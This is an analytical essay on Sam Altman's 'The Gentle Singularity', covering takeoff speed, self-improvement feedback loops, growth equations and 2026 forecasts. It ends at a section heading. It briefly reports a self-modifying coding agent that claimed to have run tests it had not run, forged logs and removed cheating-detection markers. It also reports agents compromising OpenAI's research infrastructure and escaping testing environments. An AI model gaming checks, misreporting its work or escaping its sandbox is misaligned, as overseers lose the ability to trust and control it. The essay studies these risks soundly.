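An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, so Altman presumably meant that nobody could now prevent the takeoff. It is less clear what had started. Takeoff is usually said to begin with the first AGI, but later in the essay Altman asked readers how it would have sounded in 2020 to have "something close to AGI by 2025", which implies that AGI had not yet arrived. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, defined takeoff for Fortune's readers as the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and Altman probably meant the same. Counting from that moment instead of from the first AGI makes the same takeoff longer, as a looser definition of AGI would.

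Altman next wrote that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", meaning the scientific insights that led to GPT-4 and o3. He didn't use this to argue for a gentle takeoff, though it could have been his best argument. Sandberg and Shulman had expected takeoff to be slow if the bottleneck is hardware and sudden if it is a missing idea. If researchers already have most of the ideas, the speed depends on how fast people can build chip factories and power stations. But Altman went on to suggest that AI might discover better algorithms and new "computing substrates" (kinds of physical device to compute with), which would be new ideas.

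He then gave some dates.

| Date | Forecast | Altman's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Agents do real cognitive work | "Has seen the arrival" |
| 2026 | Systems work out novel insights | "Will likely" |
| 2027 | Robots do tasks in the real world | "May" |
| 2030 | One person gets much more done than in 2020 | "Will be a striking change" |
| 2030s | Intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" | "Are going to" |

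Altman was more cautious about 2027 than about the decade after it. He gave no date for superintelligence, although nine months earlier he had suggested "a few thousand days".

The essay's most important claim for takeoff is that scientists were already reporting that AI made them "two or three times more productive". Altman gave no source, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. The economist Robin Hanson asked why scientists' wages hadn't doubled or tripled, a weak objection because pay can take years to catch up with output. Experiments are better evidence. The evaluation group METR found that early 2025 models slowed experienced open-source programmers down (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026), though newer models seem to speed them up. In July 2026 METR (2026) was still warning readers to be careful with self-reported gains of two to four times.

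Altman thought the most significant thing about advanced AI was that it could speed up AI research. He granted that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The word "larval" suggests that a fuller version would follow, and he had earlier called self-improving AI "really scary" in Nate Silver's book.

Altman described other loops. AI makes money, which pays for data centres, which run better AI, which makes more money. If people build the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", those robots could then mine ore, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output was doubling every six months, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*. A shortage of precision gears would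 cap production at about 500,000 a year, though Epoch AI expects that ceiling to rise. If the growth rate and the ceiling both held, companies would make the millionth robot in 2029.

Altman expected the cost of intelligence to fall to nearly the cost of electricity as data centres begin to build other data centres. He said the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would power nearly 20,000 queries.

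Altman thought people would cope with these changes because they can adapt to almost anything. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would grow rich enough to consider policies it never could before. He wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and he hoped that jobs a thousand years from now would look just as fake to people today.

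Near the end, he proposed a two-step plan. The first step is to solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably acts on what people "collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure was social media feeds, which are very good at keeping people scrolling at the expense of what they want from life. The second step is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of any person, company or country.

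### A decade in a year, or in a month

The essay's fastest forecast is conditional. Altman wrote that if researchers "can do a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", the rate of progress will obviously be quite different. Those speeds would be 10 and 120 times the normal rate.

| | At the 2025 pace | Ten times faster | 120 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of research | 12 months | 5 weeks | 3 days |
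| From GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 33 months | 3.3 months | 8 days |
| A four-year takeoff | 4 years | 5 months | 12 days |

The last row uses a takeoff of four years, which Altman's *Three Observations* seemed to imply if superintelligence is six steps beyond AGI. At 120 times the speed, that takeoff would last 12 days, which is within Yudkowsky's range for a foom. Altman had told Fridman that he was very afraid of fast takeoffs.

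He wasn't forecasting a 12-day takeoff, since "if we can" is a condition and research is only one of the things that progress needs. Large training runs take months, and ten times as many experiments may need ten times as many chips. But even the slower rate he mentions, a decade of research in a year, is hard to call gentle, because researchers would get through forty years of work in one US presidential term. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers this case, where AI research follows its usual course but ten times faster. Ord thinks it would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, because safety research, company decisions and governments would not speed up to match.

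### Is it one smooth curve?

Altman's main argument for gentleness is that technological progress is exponential and "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is "one smooth curve". He asked readers to compare how AI's progress since 2020 would have sounded in 2020 with what those years were actually like.

This is true of exponential growth. If a quantity x starts at x₀ and grows exponentially, then x = x₀·e^(kt), where t is time and k is the constant growth rate. If x doubles every year, then in any given year it was 1/32 of its current size five years ago and will be 32 times its current size five years from now. Someone who redraws the graph every year, with the current value always at the same height, will draw the same curve each time, and the steep part will always seem about to begin.

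But this holds for any value of k. A quantity that doubles every week also follows one smooth curve that looks flat behind and vertical ahead. So even if Altman is right about the shape of the curve, the shape is no reason to expect that living through it will be manageable.

The shape of the curve also depends on what it measures. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which improve roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, Elo, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Altman's rule in *Three Observations* implies that intelligence would grow only linearly if resources grew exponentially.

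The loops he described are a bigger problem, because they change k. If k is 0.5 a year, x grows about 1.65-fold annually. If AI lets people do a decade of research in a year, k becomes 5 and x grows about 148-fold annually. The curve then bends sharply upwards, and people can no longer predict its future path from the flat stretch behind.

If the gains feed back into the research, k keeps rising. Ord sets out the standard model for this, in which AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Suppose AI becomes twice as efficient, so a company can run twice as many AI researchers. They duplicate some of each other's work, so they get only 1.74 times as much done. Further progress is also 1.23 times harder, because the easy improvements have already been made. The growth rate still rises by a factor of 1.74/1.23, or about 1.41, with each doubling of efficiency.

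In Yudkowsky's bond example, the rate of interest stayed fixed. Here it goes up as the investor gets richer. The equation is

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a)

where a measures how strongly progress speeds up further progress. When a is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. In the example a is 0.5, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41. If improvements get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers, a is negative and growth slows down.

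To find when x becomes infinite, divide both sides by x^(1+a) and add up the time that each small increase takes, from x₀ upwards. When a is positive, the total is finite:

T = 1/(a·k·x₀^a)

With x₀ = 1, k = 0.5 and a = 0.5, T is 1/(0.5 × 0.5), or four years.

| Years | Research gets harder (a = −0.5) | Plain exponential (a = 0) | Self-reinforcing (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
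| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The right-hand column is also smooth, with no jump or corner before the end. Over the first two years x grows fourfold, and over the next two it becomes infinite. Somebody who did Altman's exercise at the end of the second year, and found the past two years quite manageable, would learn nothing useful about the next two.

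The three columns are almost the same after one year. At that point, the world would feel "much less weird" than expected in all three, so Altman's opening observation, even if true, doesn't show which kind of takeoff has started.

Nobody knows whether a is positive. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reduces this to whether doubling research effort on algorithms, with the same chips, at least doubles their quality. It concludes from past research that it might not, but there is a good chance it does. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for such returns suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are poor and the models are badly specified.

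Measured AI progress since 2024 doesn't look like a single exponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, used to double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that it more recently doubled every three and a half months, which raises annual growth from about threefold to about tenfold. This shows that the growth rate k has changed at least once, but not that it will keep rising. A single improvement such as reasoning models could move progress from one exponential to a steeper one. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

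### What would stop it

Something always stops this kind of growth before it reaches infinity. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot showed in *Doomsday* that if human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) uses the equation above to explain their result. Population left that curve decades ago, when people began to have fewer children. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examines the pattern with data up to 2023 and describes the end of this kind of growth.

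AI will run into limits too. Ord lists several, including how good silicon chips and neural networks can get, and training data that leaves out much of what people know. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to bend the curve of AI progress into an S-shape well before any singularity, but they say nobody knows at what point.

A ceiling doesn't necessarily make takeoff gentle. If growth stops at 1,000 times the starting level, the plain exponential reaches that ceiling after almost 14 years, while the self-reinforcing curve reaches it in less than four.

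Ord thinks the more important limit is what he calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to build the next system. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real laboratories improve AI in steps. If every step takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so growth can be extremely fast but never infinite.

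He illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until computer speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, because engineers need at least that long to build the new machines, the first five doublings take just under four years. After that, speed doubles every month, or increases about 4,000-fold a year.

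From then on, growth is exponential again. It would be strange to call this growth gentle, even though it would fit Altman's description of a smooth curve that looks flat behind us and vertical ahead.

The robots may follow a similar pattern. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double about once a year. Growth at that steady rate would be exponential. But an economy growing at 3% takes 23 years to double, so moving from one rate to the other would be a huge change. By Christiano's test, it would be a fast takeoff unless a four-year doubling had come first.

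### Three meanings of "gentle"

A takeoff can be gentle in its speed, in how it feels to live through, or in how it ends, and these don't have to go together. Climate change is slow, and many people hardly notice it from year to year, but it can still end badly. Scientists developed the Covid vaccines at record speed, and that went well.

Altman argued mostly that takeoff would feel gentle, and wrote that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". His best evidence was how quickly people had got used to ChatGPT. This is a reasonable guess about the early years, since people do get used to things. But only people who come through a change safely can look back and call it manageable, so their experience is a biased sample.

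Altman said much less about speed. The singularity "happens bit by bit", he wrote, and "the merge happens slowly", meaning the gradual joining of people and machines. He had held this view since at least 2017, when he wrote in *The Merge* that the process had already started, with phones telling people what to do. But he also pointed out then that computing power and the number of people working on AI were both growing exponentially, and warned that "double exponential functions get away from you fast". Multiplying two exponentials gives only a steeper exponential, but he was right that gradual change can become too fast for people to keep up with. His conclusion in 2017 was that the whole world should take the change more seriously and begin to coordinate, but by 2025 he had concluded that it would be manageable.

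Altman mostly expressed a hope about the outcome, ending the essay with "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." His plan begins with solving alignment, so the rest of it assumes that most of what could make the outcome bad has already been dealt with.

Altman's black hole metaphor fits better than he may have intended. Someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the event horizon, but they could no longer get out, and gravity would tear them apart further in.

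### What the 2023 post had and the essay lacks

Comparing the essay with OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* shows how much Altman left out.

| Subject | February 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Developers will probably need to do it together | Not mentioned |
| Computing power for training | Leading developers may need to limit its growth | Grows through self-reinforcing loops |
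| Outside checks | Audits, review before training, public standards for stopping | Not mentioned |
| Governments | Should have insight into large training runs | Not mentioned, apart from "good governance" |
| Danger | OpenAI acts as if the risks are existential, and success is "far from guaranteed" | "Serious challenges", and "some things will go really wrong" |
| End of takeoff | Probably quick | "Bit by bit" |
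| Concentrated power | An autocratic regime with a lead could do grievous harm | No person, company or country should have too much |
| Freedom for users | Wide, within limits that society sets | The same |

The last two rows show some continuity, and Altman may still have believed in all of the company's policy, which a short essay on a personal blog needn't repeat. But in 2023 he had said that developers should slow down at "critical junctures", and the start of takeoff sounds like one. If he still thought so in June 2025, the essay was the natural place to say it.

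The omission also leaves a gap in the plan, which is to solve alignment first and then distribute superintelligence widely. The feedback loops are already running, and Altman didn't say what happens if superintelligence is ready before anyone has solved alignment. In 2023 the answer would presumably have been to slow down.

### The reception

Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of OpenAI, responded within hours. According to Wilkins's *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*, he wrote that Altman kept making bigger promises that were harder to keep, and asked whether Elizabeth Holmes, who defrauded investors in her blood-testing company, had done the same. Altman answered that OpenAI had hundreds of millions of happy users and the world's fifth-biggest website. Marcus said he disputed none of that and objected only to hype that overstated what AI could do "today and in the near future".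 The part about the near future now looks wrong, because by 2026 AI had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Neither man discussed whether the takeoff would be gentle.

Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, came closer to addressing this question. He called the essay a classic example of Altman's futurism because it hyped the promise of AGI while playing down its arrival. This describes the tension between the loops and the title well, because if the loops work as Altman described, AGI's arrival deserves more attention than he gave it.

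Kahn thought that Altman was placing himself in the slow, "or at least, slowish", takeoff camp, and that new research might support the claim about self-improvement. Weeks earlier, a team including the researcher Jeff Clune and the company Sakana AI had described the "Darwin Goedel Machine", a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It tries a benchmark, studies the logs, makes one change to its code and tries again. The team keeps every working version in an archive, even the worse ones, so the agent can branch off from an earlier design. After 80 generations, its score on a common coding test rose from 20% to 50%.

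The agent also sometimes cheated by claiming to have run tests it hadn't run and forging the logs. When the team rewarded it for doing this less, it improved in many cases, but in others it removed the markers the team used to detect the cheating. Kahn concluded that Altman might be right about the event horizon, but that it was not yet clear whether the singularity would be gentle.

The experiment is better evidence for the second half of that conclusion. The agent changed the software around a language model but not the model itself. Ord thinks such loops run out of improvements quickly unless the model changes too.

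The most detailed criticism came from Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but objected to nearly all of them. On adaptation, he compared some changes to decapitation, which nobody can adapt to because it kills them. People have adapted to every technology so far, but those technologies were all tools, and people remained the most capable agents. He also noted that it would take little for the 2030s to be "not wildly different" in the way Altman described, since people already loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BCE.

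He used chess to question both the merge and the future of work. Computers overtook people at chess, then for a while a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but eventually the person added nothing. People still play chess against each other, which fits Altman's remark that people care about other people and not much about machines. But the human player is the point of chess, and few people care in the same way whether their accountant is human.

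Mowshowitz summed up Altman's plan for alignment as "solve alignment". He also thought the plan's two steps conflicted, since an AI that acts on what everyone collectively wants can't also do whatever each user asks. Altman's answer is for society to set broad limits and leave users free within them, and he wanted discussion of those limits to start as soon as possible. Mowshowitz complained that Altman was avoiding that discussion himself. The journalist Matt Yglesias wished that Altman would name the new policies a richer world might consider. Mowshowitz partly defended Altman on this, arguing that anyone who proposes painful trade-offs before they are clearly necessary will get attacked.

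Critics disagreed about how well Altman had stated the alignment problem. The forecaster Eli Lifland thought the social media example gave the wrong impression, because he worried that nobody would be able to align superintelligence with any goal, whether short-term or long-term. Jeffrey Ladish replied that Altman was wildly optimistic but had picked the right target. Lifland's complaint seems fair, because social media companies know how to make their feeds serve users better and choose not to, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence do what anyone wants. The news roundup *AI #120* added that part of the essay's trick was to focus readers on jobs.

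The best defence of the essay's thesis is that new technology spreads slowly. McKay, in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, described the essay as "revolutionary technology meeting evolutionary adoption" and thought this might be the most important story of the time. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* was also somewhat sympathetic to the thesis, because important inventions have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect daily life to change gradually at first. It is a much weaker reason to expect gradual change in the loop that matters most, in which a laboratory uses its own AI to build better AI, because the laboratory doesn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to adopt anything.

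Faster, Please!, a newsletter that generally welcomes rapid progress, was less convinced by the dates. It found no sign of a short timeline in economic statistics, business adoption or financial markets. It also quoted Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, as saying that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were making "very bold, very testable predictions" and that people would soon know whether they were right. The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 can be tested that soon, but Altman gave no way to test whether the singularity is gentle. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 he was saying we were now in the singularity.

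## The essay's forecasts against the record, and Altman's "faster takeoff than I originally thought"

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman gave dates for three developments: agents that do real cognitive work in 2025, systems that work out novel insights in 2026, and robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027. By December 2026, the first two had arrived, and a year remained for the third.

The first was hardly a forecast, because Altman wrote in June 2025 that the agents were already here. But according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company still made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, median use had risen to more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives $2,400 a day for October. In *Reflections*, Altman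 had also said that agents might materially change what companies produce in 2025. That was probably about a year too early, if even OpenAI's researchers made only modest use of them until the end of that year.

### New mathematics in 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that the proof had been checked by computer. The agents' combined running time was about 880,000 hours, equal to about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

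The credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof for the harder case with no outside force.

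Altman had predicted systems that work out insights, so it matters whether people supplied the important one in this proof. But his forecast doesn't depend on the proof. In October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The formal proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, according to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速*, on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026).

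Altman was right about 2026, and OpenAI's later forecast was too cautious. In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but a solution to a Millennium Prize problem is already a significant discovery.

The robot forecast is harder to score because it is vague. Welding robots have worked in car factories for decades, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers years before the essay, so read literally, the forecast came true before Altman made it. He presumably meant general-purpose robots, such as the humanoids he discussed elsewhere in the essay. If production kept doubling every six months from Epoch AI's figure of 16,000 for 2025, companies made about 64,000 humanoids in 2026. That would still be far short of the million after which Altman expected robots to start building more robots, and a production figure doesn't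 show how many of them do useful work without a person steering. Altman wrote only that 2027 "may" bring such robots, so he could hardly be proved wrong.

### A research intern by September 2026

In the forecast that matters most for takeoff, Altman called AI's help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but he didn't say when the full version would arrive. OpenAI gave a timetable in October 2025, when he and Pachocki held a livestream on the day of the company's restructuring. They wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. There was some doubt about the timetable from the start. Palazzolo's article the next day was headlined *How Realistic is OpenAI’s 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?*

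On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. Three days earlier it had released GPT-6 Astra, which Pachocki called the research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Brockman said AGI was here.

OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition requires the system to handle long tasks but allows a lot of supervision. In the preceding six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, so a system that needs help several times a day could still qualify. Even the 2028 system is supposed to work under human supervision. OpenAI also wrote the definition itself and judged its own progress against it.

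In November OpenAI published a more detailed account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated how often agents completed tasks without human help, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

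OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. Such a change could produce the whole reported rise in the success rate, even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose agents always complete 60% of tidy tasks and 10% of messy ones. If 26% of the tasks in March are tidy, the agents succeed 23% of the time. If researchers then learn what agents are good for, and 72% of the tasks in October are tidy, the success rate is 46%.

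That is unlikely to be the full explanation, since OpenAI released much stronger models over the same months. The table could even understate how much the agents improved, because OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time.

### From tasks to the speed of research

Even if agents did become twice as good at these tasks, research did not become twice as fast. Suppose researchers can hand over a fraction f of their work, and agents succeed at a fraction p of it. Describing each task and checking the result takes a fraction c of the time the task would have taken by hand. When an agent fails, the researcher does the task after all. A day's work then takes

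T = 1 − f(p − c)

days, and the researcher works 1/T times as fast. The next table uses OpenAI's success rates, but the other numbers are invented: researchers can hand over half their work (f = 0.5), and checking takes a fifth of the time (c = 0.2).

| Agents' success rate | Days needed for a day's work | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two-to-four-hour tasks, March) | 0.985 | 1.02 |
| 46% (the same, October) | 0.87 | 1.15 |
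| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 0.705 | 1.42 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 1.67 |

In March the agents save barely more effort than it takes to check them, and in October they make the researcher 15% faster. Perfect agents would make the researcher only 1.67 times as fast, because people still do the other half of the work, including deciding what to research. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote.

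This leaves out some advantages of agents. They work at night, several can run at once, and a researcher can have one try an idea that wouldn't have been worth an afternoon of the researcher's own time. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, that figure only adds up how long agents run, including several at the same time, so an agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug counts as a full workday.

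Another limit is computing power. Agents can write code for experiments much faster than a company can obtain the chips to run them. On LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's November charts showed agent use up about tenfold since July. Lines of code per contributor had also risen steeply, enough to suggest an eightfold gain in productivity if taken at face value. Experiments per researcher, however, had almost levelled off. The experiments may have got better, but if agents had made research several times faster, one would expect at least some more of them.

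OpenAI's staff survey gives a rough idea of how much the agents help. To have frontier agents for three months, the median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount or, alternatively, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, each person gets about 1.67 times as much done. The computing trade-off implies about 1.4 times as much work per chip. Both figures rest on answers to a hypothetical question, and both are below the "two or three times" that Altman reported hearing from scientists in June 2025, although those scientists were using much weaker models.

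An outside evaluation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but it had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgement. Grendel1209 thought OpenAI's data should lower confidence in it, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, and if agents had nearly doubled the pace at one company, they should have had a very visible effect at the other.

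In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same OpenAI report to argue more broadly that AI's time horizon on real research was growing much more slowly than forecasts of a fast takeoff had predicted. Those forecasts often extend the trend in METR's time horizon. Naam estimates that benchmarks implied the best AI in September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability, while OpenAI's figures for real research implied a length of about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter.

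The comparison is a bit unfair to the agents, because benchmark designers choose tasks that somebody can complete and a computer can mark, whereas researchers sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible. If a quarter of the requests are impossible, no agent can reach an 80% success rate at any task length. Naam's addendum discusses this objection. But a laboratory's work includes the badly specified requests, so his figures are the better guide to how much of that work agents can take over. OpenAI itself wrote that the pace of research would probably not rise as fast as its measures of agent use.

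The best evidence that the loop has partly closed concerns where research ideas come from. OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop", and they credited people with the ideas they examined behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. An AI that helps find the method for training the next AI is past the larval stage, even if it can't yet do the job unaided.

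### Seven times faster

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining alone. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Doing this for every token (a word or piece of a word) and averaging gives the loss:

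L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. Reversing the logarithm turns a loss L into a typical probability, e^(−L). Huxiu gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that models began to produce a steady stream of breakthroughs on open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%, and the gaps between them look small for such a large difference in ability.

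Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the numbers for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted 13 models by release date and fitted two straight lines, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by the same percentage, and so by a smaller amount than the last.

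The number needs care because all of the test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so a company that puts more code into its training data can lower this loss without improving the model as much elsewhere. The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz reports Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it himself. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new way of dividing text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the later models would look worse than they are and progress in 2024 would look flatter than it was.

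Progress during the slow period was also uneven. By Huxiu's figures, the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, then barely moved for almost three years, until after GPT-5.2. METR's slow rate averages a quick drop and a long plateau, so "seven times faster" depends a good deal on the starting point.

Nor does it mean that capability is growing seven times faster. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure. OpenAI's models improved enormously during the plateau, but an observer could have learned almost nothing about that improvement from the data for those years.

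People also disagree about what caused the bend. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks it can be explained without any contribution from AI. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem. Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then train bigger models in quick succession on chips it already had. This is a compute overhang within OpenAI, of the kind Altman warned about in 2023.

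Some rough arithmetic supports gw. If a model reached 0.76 by autumn 2026, when the big mathematical results came out, the loss had fallen by 0.15 in the three and a half years since GPT-4, or about 0.04 a year. That is roughly double METR's slow rate, not seven times it. Many results can come out in a short time without the models having improved equally fast.

But both explanations could be true, since OpenAI's researchers say Codex contributed to the later pretraining work. They differ mainly in what should happen next. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall should slow once the old ideas and spare chips are used up. If AI is producing a growing share of the ideas, the fall should continue or steepen.

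### Altman's revisions

Altman had changed his forecasts well before OpenAI published any of this. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, he said early superintelligence might arrive by the end of 2028. His estimate in September 2024 was "a few thousand days", and even two thousand days from then would be March 2030, more than a year after the new date, although "early" superintelligence is presumably less than full superintelligence.

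The definition matters here as much as it did with AGI. In September 2025, Altman suggested that superintelligence means making discoveries that humans cannot make on their own. By that definition, the Navier–Stokes proof might already count, two years ahead of the new date. But it might not, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were close to their own proof, though with AI's help.

At Express Adda, an interview event run by The Indian Express, Altman said takeoff would be faster than he had originally thought, and called this "stressful and anxiety-inducing". In January 2025 he had only called a fast takeoff more plausible than before; now he expected one. This is a substantive change, but we can't say how large, because he gave no length of time and "originally" could refer to March 2023, when he told Metz to expect a very slow takeoff, and almost any takeoff would be faster than that.

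Altman's tone had also changed. Eight months earlier he had written that living through the singularity would probably feel "impressive but manageable". It is hard to imagine the February remark in that June essay, although someone can find a thing manageable and still be anxious about it.

Altman probably had good reasons for saying this. METR's bend falls in the same month, and because METR uses release dates, OpenAI must have trained the first of the better models before then. Altman would have known about those models, and about Spud, when he spoke. But if gw is right, he was seeing two years of delayed progress arrive at once, which is easy to mistake for a permanent change of speed.

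The best-argued doubt at the time came from Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March. Lambert agreed that AI tools were transforming engineering and research jobs, and expected a year or more of rapid progress. But he thought that self-improvement, though real, would not lead to a fast takeoff, because some of the gain is lost in each round. In the equation for self-reinforcing growth, *a* would be zero or negative. The rapid progress since March doesn't refute Lambert, because he predicted it. He doubted that it would keep reinforcing itself, and one year of rapid progress can't settle that.

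In July, Altman said that we are now in the singularity, Fortune reported. This adds little to his June 2025 claim that we were past the event horizon, particularly since he uses both terms loosely. He had also hoped that humanity would scale "uneventfully" through superintelligence. Also in July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down part of its training system. By November, California was suing the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their testing environments, according to EconoTimes.

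OpenAI's leaders now describe the pace in different tones. Brockman announced AGI alongside a product release, while Pachocki wrote three days later that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki thought the acceleration was creating new dangers. In its own report that weekend, OpenAI conceded that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

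In November Pachocki added that an "avalanche" of advances in deep learning could come as soon as 2027, as one had in mathematics. That image fits poorly with Altman's description of AI's progress as one smooth curve, and with OpenAI's statement in March 2025 that it no longer expected a discontinuous moment. Pachocki called the avalanche only a possibility, but if pretraining follows mathematics, a field could change very little for years and then a great deal within months.

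## The 2026 turn to slowing down: the September pause and the proposal to limit superintelligence

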